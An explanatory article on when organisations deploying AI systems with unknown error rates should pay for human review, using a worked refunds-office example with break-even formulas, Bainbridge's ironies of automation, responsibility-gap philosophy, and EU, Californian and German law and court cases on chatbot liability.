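# Human review or autonomous operation for AI systems whose error rate is unknown

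## What it means for an AI system to act alone with an unknown error rate

An AI system acts alone when its decision takes effect before a person has checked it. Its error rate is the share of its decisions that are wrong for a specified task, population of cases and period. Organisations use AI systems to settle customers' claims, read medical scans, drive cars and write software. The organisation that uses a system is its deployer, as distinct from the developer that built it. Deployers often have to decide how much human checking to pay for without knowing how often the system is wrong.

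That decision depends on when a person is worth keeping, what evidence would justify removing that person, and which arrangement of people and software suits the job. The term "human review" is too vague for answering these questions because it covers arrangements that work quite differently.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the vocabulary developed in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (human in the loop), those that pick targets and fire while an operator can override them (human on the loop), and those that fire without any human input (human out of the loop). When the same terms are applied to office work, a human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, a human on the loop watches the system act and can step in, and a system with the human out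 of the loop acts alone.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the difference between a person "in the loop" and a person "on the loop" is their causal role in the decision, and has little to do with how closely they are involved. A person in the loop must contribute before any decision can be made, whereas a person on the loop can redirect a process that would otherwise continue without them. If the queue stops when the person is away, that person is in the loop. A mandatory sign-off therefore puts someone in the loop even if they barely read the file, while a short window for a veto puts them on the loop.

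For example, an AI system might read each refund request sent to a shop and decide whether to pay. It makes an error if it pays a refund that the shop's policy excludes or refuses one that the policy allows.

| The refunds office | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requests decided each month | 10,000 |
| Cost of a wrong decision | $400 |
| Cost of a human reviewer | $5 a case |
| Catch rate (share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects) | 60% |
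| False override rate (share of the AI's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes) | 1% |

Each percentage point of error means 100 wrong decisions and $40,000 in losses a month. Having a reviewer check every case costs $50,000 a month. The office doesn't know the AI's error rate, which is missing from the table.

With a human in the loop, a reviewer checks the AI's decision on every request and must approve it before any payment or refusal goes out. With a human on the loop, the system pays and refuses by itself while a supervisor watches a screen and can stop a payment. If 10,000 requests arrive over a working month of about 160 hours, that is roughly one a minute, so a supervisor who spends five minutes on one customer's order history misses the next few. When the system acts alone, its decisions go straight to the customer without a reviewer or supervisor.

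The office might still check a sample of finished cases every Friday. Baum and Laux class this kind of periodic review as a delayed form of on-the-loop supervision, and according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) it will probably become more common as systems do more by themselves. But by Friday the money has been sent or the customer has read the refusal, so the system acted alone on that case and the check can only improve later ones.

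One machine can also operate under several arrangements at once, so the labels apply to particular decisions rather than to the whole machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's formal role, which may differ from what the person actually does. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop because supervision was so limited, and cited an account of one missile-defence system whose operator had half a second to overrule it. In-the-loop review can also be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, which experimenters have measured in radiologists and others. The European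 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, pointed out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It gave the example of HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. Their formal authority is therefore poor evidence of an independent check, although frequent agreement doesn't prove bias by itself, since officers would also agree with a score that was right.

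Most organisations seem to start with a person in the loop. Almost all the practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described this as the current default, and many expected to move to on-the-loop supervision later. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to build up confidence and then "incrementally release the human". That confidence ought to rest on an error rate, but a deployer may lack one for several reasons.

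### Why nobody may know the error rate

Counting errors requires knowing the right answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that long texts and computer code often have no single correct answer to check against. Refund decisions do have one, but the office may learn it late or never. It may take months to discover that the system paid a fraudulent claim. A customer whom the system wrongly refused may shop elsewhere without complaining, in which case the office's records won't show the error. An office that counted complaints would therefore undercount errors by an amount it couldn't estimate.

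Errors can also be too rare to count. If the refunds system were wrong once in 10,000 requests, the office would expect one error a month, and more than a third of months would have none. The manager would learn very little from a month without errors. That hardly matters when an error costs $400, but it matters a great deal when an error can kill. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

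An error rate measured in testing may also not hold in use, because the cases can differ. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. It attributes the failure to unusual light and obstacles that were scarce in the system's training data. Office work changes too, as when the shop launches a product with different return terms or fraudsters learn which phrases get a payment. Even rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can affect performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models differ substantially in how well they cope with such rewording. Applying last year's error rate to new requests therefore requires separate evidence that it still holds.

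The easiest gap to overlook arises when the deployer has measured the system only with a person correcting it. Suppose the refunds office has a reviewer check every case and later finds that 295 of the month's 10,000 final decisions were wrong. Given the catch rate and false override rate in the table, the AI must have made 500 errors. The reviewer caught 300 of them, missed 200, and changed 95 correct decisions to wrong ones. Without the reviewer, the office would have 500 wrong decisions a month.

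That calculation works only because the table supplies the catch rate. Had the reviewer caught 90% of errors, the same 295 wrong outcomes would mean the AI had been wrong about 2,170 times, an error rate of nearly 22%. An office that records only final outcomes can't tell a decent system with a mediocre reviewer from a bad system with an excellent one. It could tell them apart by logging the reviewer's changes, since the better reviewer would have changed about 2,000 decisions and the weaker one about 400. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about coding assistants, which spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person approves the output first. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

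### Why a benchmark score doesn't fill the gap

Developers publish benchmark scores, the results of running a system on a fixed set of tasks. An error rate applies only to a particular task, population and period, so a system that scores 95% on a benchmark may not have a 5% error rate on the tasks an organization gives it.

τ-bench is a good test of this because it is so close to the refunds office. It simulates customer service, with an AI agent that issues refunds, changes bookings and processes cancellations. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier team had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They used only the other 26, and accuracy was significantly higher on those than on the full set. Some of what had looked like the agents' errors were the test's. And 26 clean airline tasks are a thin basis for predicting 10,000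 decisions a month under another company's refund policy.

An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Two systems can both score 90% but fail in different ways. One handles nine kinds of request correctly every time and gets the tenth kind wrong every time. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request, so two customers with identical claims can get opposite answers. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.64. The first is much easier to manage, because the office can give the tenth kind of request to a person.

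The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found low consistency from run to run in all of them. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. The tests covered two benchmarks with one software set-up for each, so the models might do better with other set-ups. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a somewhat more hopeful result from a small sample, in which the more accurate agents were also more consistent.

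A plain accuracy score also doesn't separate trivial errors from serious ones. In the customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model. A refunds office would want to know this but couldn't learn it from the overall score. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A benchmark can help a deployer choose which systems to try, but the deployer has to measure the error rate on its own cases.

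### An unknown rate and an unowned error

An AI system acting alone may have an unknown error rate, and its errors may also be unowned, meaning that no identifiable person or organisation can be made to explain, pay for and correct them. Either problem can occur without the other, though people who worry about AI acting alone often conflate them.

A company can be liable for an AI system's mistake even when the system's error rate is unknown, as a case against Air Canada shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that the chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare retroactively, and that the airline's staff later explained that this wasn't allowed. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects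 Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* quotes the tribunal's view that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected that defence. It held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, according to *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*. Business Law Today reports that it awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Moffatt didn't have to show how often the chatbot misled other customers.

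An error rate can also be known while responsibility for the errors is unclear. Suppose a careful check of past cases at the refunds office puts the AI's error rate at 2%, or 200 wrong decisions a month. A customer whom the system wrongly refused asks why. The office blames the software supplier. The supplier blames the policy document that the office uploaded, or perhaps the contractor who configured the system, and no record shows which of them caused the refusal. No contract settles who pays, so unless the law does, nobody is responsible for those 200 errors. More generally, Bengio and colleagues write that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that it remains uncertain whether existing liability rules can cope.

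A deployer has to deal with both the unknown error rate and the unclear responsibility for errors. Better measurement would not help that customer. Even with a clear line of responsibility, Air Canada would not have known how many other passengers had received bad advice.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic objection to keeping a person in place as a precaution against an unknown error rate comes from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). The paper discusses chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest. The operator's remaining work was mostly watching the automatic system for faults and taking over when it failed.

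People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She observed that making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem led her to write that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

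Automation also takes away the practice operators need to take over. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may have only a beginner's skill when the system fails and the plant is behaving strangely. Bainbridge feared that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

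Her paper is a short review with evidence from control rooms, so it applies unevenly to the refunds office. The half-hour limit applies most directly to the supervisor on the loop, who watches a screen where almost everything is fine. A reviewer in the loop always has a case to deal with, and is more at risk of what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. Both are also at risk of losing practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites an experiment in which high-school students did better in practice sessions with unrestricted access to generative AI, then scored lower in exams once they lost it. Because those students were still learning the subject, the result applies more to the next reviewer the office hires than to the experienced one it has.

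The refunds office's 60% catch rate is therefore unlikely to stay constant. If the AI improves, the reviewer sees fewer errors, gets less practice at spotting them and has less reason to look. Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or failing that to train them on a simulator. In the refunds office, reviewers would decide some requests without seeing the AI's answer. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the greatest investment in training that person, but the refunds office's $5 a case does not cover any training.

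## Working out when human review is worth its cost

Human review is worthwhile when the errors a reviewer removes would have cost more than the reviewer's time and own mistakes. Deployers easily overlook those mistakes. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) recommends counting the correct outputs a reviewer changes, as well as the errors the reviewer corrects or misses. These unnecessary changes matter most when the AI is rarely wrong, because almost every output the reviewer sees is already correct.

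### The error rate after review

Call the AI's error rate *p*, the catch rate *d* and the false override rate *f*. The reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the AI's errors, which leaves *p*(1 − *d*) of all decisions wrong. The reviewer also spoils a share *f* of the decisions that the AI got right, which adds (1 − *p*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the AI in the refunds office is wrong 1% of the time, or 100 times a month. The reviewer catches 60 of those errors and misses 40, but also changes 99 of the 9,900 correct decisions to wrong ones. That leaves 139 wrong decisions, so the review has cost $50,000 and raised the error rate from 1% to about 1.4%.

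This reviewer catches 60% of wrong decisions (*d*) and overrides 1% of correct ones (*f*). Because there are 99 correct decisions for every wrong one, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the system's own error rate, *p*, equals *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 1.6% here. Below that rate, review increases errors even if it is free.

Doctors have the same problem with imperfect tests. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived a "testing" threshold, the probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues give the formula in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023). If we treat an AI error as the disease and the reviewer as the test, and assume that a needless change does as much harm as a needed one does good,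 the formula reduces to *f*/(*d* + *f*).

### The break-even error rate

Now add the money. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing a case and *L* the cost of a wrong decision. Without review, a case loses *pL* on average. With review, it costs *c* plus *L* times the error rate that remains. Review is the cheaper option when *p* is above

(*c* + *fL*) / ((*d* + *f*)*L*)

For the refunds office, the top of the fraction is $5 plus 1% of $400, or $9. The bottom is 61% of $400, or $244, so the break-even error rate is about 3.7%.

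| AI error rate | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review | Monthly cost without review | Monthly cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 139 | $40,000 | $105,600 |
| 2% | 200 | 178 | $80,000 | $121,200 |
| 3.7% | 370 | 244 | $148,000 | $147,700 |
| 5% | 500 | 295 | $200,000 | $168,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 490 | $400,000 | $246,000 |

These costs cover only errors and reviewers' time, so they aren't enough to decide whether the office should use AI at all. At 2%, review removes only 22 errors a month, at more than $2,200 each.

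Factories have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming advised inspecting every incoming part if the defect rate exceeds the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of missing a defect, and otherwise inspecting none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes his example of a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each circuit when a bad one cost $30 to fix later. The break-even defect rate was 1% and the actual rate was 0.015%, so testing wasted nearly $18 per television. Deming's rule assumes that inspectors make no mistakes. The refunds office's break-even rate would be 1.25% with a perfect reviewer, but the real reviewer's mistakes roughly triple it.

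The same equation can show how good the reviewer has to be. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) calculates a break-even accuracy for reviewers, and the refunds office can calculate a break-even catch rate the same way. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must catch at least 44% of its errors to be worth the money. A reviewer who started at 60% and lost practice, as Bainbridge feared, could fall below that without anyone noticing. If the AI is wrong less than about 2.2% of the time, even a reviewer who caught every error would cost more than they saved, given the same fee and false override rate. The office can estimate the reviewer's catch rate and false override rate by planting known errors among real cases.

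A catch rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which spending more time raises the chance of finding an error, with diminishing returns. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours of someone's time later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the ideal checker always lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, because they check less as the AI improves. Improving the AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is good enough to go unchecked. Lijo assumes the checker never spoils a correct draft, so a realistic threshold would be higher.

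### What the average hides

The $400 is an average, and a few very costly errors can account for most of it. Suppose 99 of every 100 errors cost $100 and the other costs $30,100. The average is still $400, but the break-even rate is 9.8% for the cheap errors and 1.7% for the expensive ones. If the AI is wrong on 5% of large and small claims alike, the office should review the large claims and let the AI settle the small ones. That works only if the office can tell beforehand which claims could lead to expensive errors, for example by the amount claimed. Simple error counts don't separate expensive errors from cheap ones. Lonkar points out that standard measures of text recognition treat a wrong letter in a paragraph much like a slip that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.

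Some errors are also harder to undo than others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, contrasts an AI agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. The refunds office can pay a wrongly refused customer a week late, but it may never recover money from a fraudster. It can therefore correct many wrong refusals afterwards, but it has to check payments before making them. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, adds the condition that someone must detect the failure before the harm sets in.

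Being able to reverse an error doesn't help if nobody notices it, and review may not reveal it. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supervised AI agents, ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A 60% catch rate might therefore combine 90% for obvious errors with almost nothing for hidden ones. Paying the same reviewer to spend longer on the same file won't help if the file doesn't contain the evidence needed to expose the error.

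The average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or come all at once. An AI that makes 10,000 decisions a month with a 1% error rate might make about 100 unrelated errors every month. Or it might make none for 99 months and then, after a faulty update, get every decision wrong in the hundredth, at a cost of $4 million. Human errors are usually more scattered because clerks tend to make different mistakes, such as misreading a date or overlooking a receipt. Clerks who have all read the same mistaken memo can repeat an error too, but they work more slowly than software, and one of them may question the memo.

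*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes how a configuration error in new software reactivated old code at the trading firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. The fault repeated, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, nearly $10 million a minute, before people stopped the system. Nobody could have foreseen this from the average loss per trade over the previous year. Srivastava recommends that deployers also work through severe but plausible scenarios, including one in which a shared component fails everywhere at once, even if they can't assign them probabilities.

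### Sorting a deployer's decisions

The deployer should sort types of decision by these features before applying the break-even formula. One workable order is as follows.

1. Ask how many cases a single fault could spoil before someone stopped it. If it could spoil thousands, cap what the system can do in an hour and give a named person the means to halt it. In the refunds office, a new return policy for a best-selling product belongs here, since a system that misread it would get every such request wrong.
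2. Ask whether anyone would notice an error. If not, have people investigate a random sample using evidence that the AI didn't supply. Refusals are an example, because some wrongly refused customers never complain.
3. Ask whether the organisation could undo the error cheaply once it noticed. If so, checks can wait until after the decision. If not, they have to come first, as with a payment to a bank account that the customer changed yesterday.
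4. Ask what the worst plausible error would cost. Give the expensive cases their own break-even rate, as with the claims that could lose $30,100.

A person should keep any decision whose errors would be ruinous and which neither a reviewer nor an automatic limit can make safe.

Dayos, a business-software company based in Singapore, used a similar procedure for its internal IT requests. According to IMDA, the company scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether it could reverse the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These criteria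 don't account for repeated faults, and one could continue for two weeks between audits. The case shows that a company can sort its decisions this way, but IMDA reports no error rates for the three groups, so we can't tell whether Dayos drew the lines in the right places.

### Paying for review to learn the error rate

All of this assumes the office knows the AI's error rate. If it doesn't, review has a second benefit, because the reviewer's corrections are evidence of how often the AI is wrong. That can make review worth paying for at first, even when the office's best guess at the error rate is below the break-even rate.

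Suppose the refunds office thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 6%. The average, 3.5%, is just below break-even, so under the formula the office should let the AI act alone. But a month of full review would have an expected loss of only $4,600, since it would lose the office $65,600 if the rate is 1% and save $56,400 if it is 6%. By the end of the month the office would also know which rate it has, because the reviewer would have changed about 159 decisions at 1% or 454 at 6%. If the rate turns out to be 6%, the office can keep the reviewer and go on saving $56,400 a month, which it might never have learned it could do without the trial.

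The office would learn nearly as much from a random sample. Reviewing 500 requests costs $2,500 and should produce about 8 changes at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one, which is usually enough to tell them apart. To interpret those numbers, the office needs to know the catch rate and the false override rate. The sample should also include cases that haven't been flagged as suspicious. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payments under the US food-assistance programme, with people reviewing either only the cases an AI flagged or a combination of flagged cases and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target with flags alone and 25 with the combination. Even an AI that flagged all of those errors would miss the types it couldn't detect, some of which people can find by reviewing unflagged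 cases.

Overestimating an AI's reliability can lose more time than underestimating it, which is another reason to err towards checking while its error rate is uncertain. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who underestimates the AI by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked drafts against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This result fits the model, but it is evidence about AI reviewers rather than people.

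Lijo concludes that "Autonomy is earned by checking." In the example with the 0.85% threshold, 352 consecutive drafts would have to pass a check before the user could be 95% confident that checking was unnecessary. More checking isn't useful when no likely result would change the decision. An office already sure that its AI is wrong less than 2% of the time doesn't need another month of full review, but it still needs to check a small sample in case the rate changes. Deming's rule likewise requires a factory that stops inspecting every part to keep sampling, so that it knows the process is stable. But Papadakis, a quality engineer who examined several manufacturing cases, found that some needed full inspection indefinitely.

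### Testing the rule "review whatever is high-stakes"

Many organisations use a simpler rule and involve a person wherever the stakes are high. IMDA, for instance, recommends human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions", but accepts that continuous oversight of every agent is impractical at scale.

The rule works best for slow decisions. Bank of Singapore uses AI to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, and people validate and approve each one. They have time to read the documents, and a mistake could be serious. But high stakes don't make a reviewer more accurate. As *L* grows, the cost of the reviewer's time becomes negligible and the break-even rate falls towards *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is 1.6% for the refunds reviewer. If an AI making million-dollar decisions is wrong 1% of the time, this reviewer would still make the results worse.

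The deployer can avoid that by making the reviewer's mistakes cheaper. If a wrong payment costs $40,000 and the reviewer can only hold a payment for a second look, so that a needless hold costs $20, the break-even rate drops to about 0.02%. Medicine has a similar imbalance. De Rooij and colleagues used doctors' choices in hypothetical cases to calculate thresholds for testing hospital patients with HIV for tuberculosis. The test was worth running once the probability of tuberculosis reached 0.08% for an unstable patient and 8.2% for a stable one, because missing the disease in an unstable patient is much more dangerous.

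For fast decisions the rule may be impossible to follow. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, earlier guidance from Singapore's data-protection regulator, notes that a person can't approve each trade in high-speed trading and that human approval would be impractical in a driverless car. The stakes at Knight Capital were very high, but having a person approve orders one at a time would have stopped trading. Srivastava and Sah estimate that five-minute halt triggers, with human approval only for unusual patterns of orders, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. They assumed the probabilities behind that figure, so it is only illustrative. Better testing before release, automatic limits and a quick way to stop the system are more realistic protections at that speed.

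High-volume decisions expose a different weakness, because each one looks too small to review. The ride-hailing company Grab told PDPC that it makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Reviewing them at the refunds office's $5 a case would cost $1.5 million an hour, and a poor allocation rarely hurts anyone. Grab reasonably lets the system act alone and monitors its overall performance. The refunds office would also judge each $400 decision too minor to review, even in the month when a faulty update gets all 10,000 wrong and costs it $4 million. To catch that fault, the office needs someone who checks a few decisions every day and has the authority to stop the rest.

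## Establishing who answers for the system's errors

In the break-even calculation, every wrong decision cost the refunds office $400, but customers may bear part of that cost. If half of the office's errors are wrongful refusals and customers absorb those losses, an error costs the office only $200 on average, and its break-even error rate rises from 3.7% to about 5.7%. If the AI is then wrong 5% of the time, reviewing every case would save $32,000 a month overall but leave the office $9,000 a month worse off. How much review a deployer pays for therefore depends partly on who has to answer for the errors.

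### What owning an error requires

Answering for a system's error requires someone who could have foreseen it, someone who can explain it, someone who has to pay for it, and someone who can prevent it from happening again.

A refunds office that handles 10,000 cases a month and has measured an error rate of 2% can foresee about 200 errors a month, but not which customers they will affect. Explaining an error requires records of what the system read, which instructions it had and who wrote them. Law and contracts determine who pays. Preventing a repeat requires control over whatever failed, which is often the hardest part for a deployer, because the refunds office can rewrite its policy document but can't retrain its supplier's model.

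Different parties can hold these duties and still leave someone answerable for the error. The office might compensate a wrongly refused customer, recover the money from its supplier and require the supplier to fix the fault. This works if the customer can hold one party to account and that party can make the others act. It fails when each party can blame another, as the office, the supplier and the contractor could in the earlier example.

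### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can be responsible for what a learning machine does. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine when they know how it will behave and could make it behave differently. A programmer who writes every rule of a refunds program can work out what it will do with any request, but a machine that derives its behaviour from data has no list of rules to check. If it goes on learning in use, it also makes mistakes as part of learning. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which seemed unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

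Sven Nyholm replied in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that self-driving cars and military robots don't act independently of people, who set their goals, monitor them, and can update or stop them. Nyholm thought those people were responsible for the machines, much as a supervisor answers for a subordinate. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding reasons or insisting on better conduct, and that some of these still work when ordinary blame doesn't fit.

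In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished gaps in four kinds of responsibility: blame for a wrong, the ability to explain one's conduct to others, the answerability of public bodies to citizens, and the duty to prevent harm. A measure that closes one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund, for example, can pay the victim without anyone explaining what happened.

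Matthias's argument is most convincing about blame for a particular decision. It is much weaker about payment, because the law already makes some people, such as the keepers of dangerous animals, pay for harm they couldn't predict. Matthias also overlooks the earlier choice to let the system act alone. Staff at the refunds office may be unable to foresee that the AI will refuse a particular customer, but the manager who made that choice without measuring the AI's error rate can be asked why.

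### Elish's moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame for events they had little control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

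Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Bainbridge had described this loss of skill a generation earlier.

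The person nearest to a system's error is sometimes really at fault. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent as they monitored the automation. Although the company had contributed to the failure, prosecutors found no basis for charging it. They charged only the driver, who was partly to blame and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

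Experiments suggest that the public's bias is narrower than Elish's cases might imply. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical fatal crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. Both have usually made an error when a mistake gets through human review, since the AI must make the mistake and the reviewer must miss it.

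### Laws that call for a person

Two European laws deal directly with human involvement, but neither settles who pays for a system's errors. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan would qualify, but a refused refund is probably too minor in most cases. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

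Having a person sign off on a decision doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a loan officer formally makes the decision but nearly always follows the score.

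The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states no longer included the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but they still had to negotiate the final law, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 remains in force.

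Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the postponed start dates for these requirements as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The refunds system isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 wouldn't require the office to keep its reviewer.

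Even where Article 14 applies, it does little for a person the system has already harmed. A Munich court, LG München I (2026), observed that the Act gives such a person only the right to complain to the market regulator, in addition to any remedies under other laws. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

### Laws and rulings on who pays

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective system even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products sold from then on. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. This answers part of Matthias's worry, because a victim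 doesn't need to show that anyone foresaw the error.

But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer wrongly refused a refund by the system would have to rely on contract or consumer law. A wrong output also doesn't prove a defect. A diagnostic system that misses one tumour in a thousand might still be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

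DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes AB 316, a 2025 California law for civil cases in which someone claims that an AI system harmed them. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system can't argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", but can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else shares the fault. Under this law, the refunds office couldn't blame the AI, but it could blame the supplier's faulty update. It might also argue that it couldn't have foreseen an error because it had never measured the error rate. A claimant would probably reply that failing to measure it was negligent.

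Air Canada lost its case in 2024 without any such statute. Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on May 12, 2026, in a case against Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company. Its chatbot had wrongly described the company's two managing directors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. According to the judgment, published by the consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's website had advertised specialist qualifications for some of its other doctors but never for the directors. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, as the law firm Härting explains. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, banned the false claims, and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

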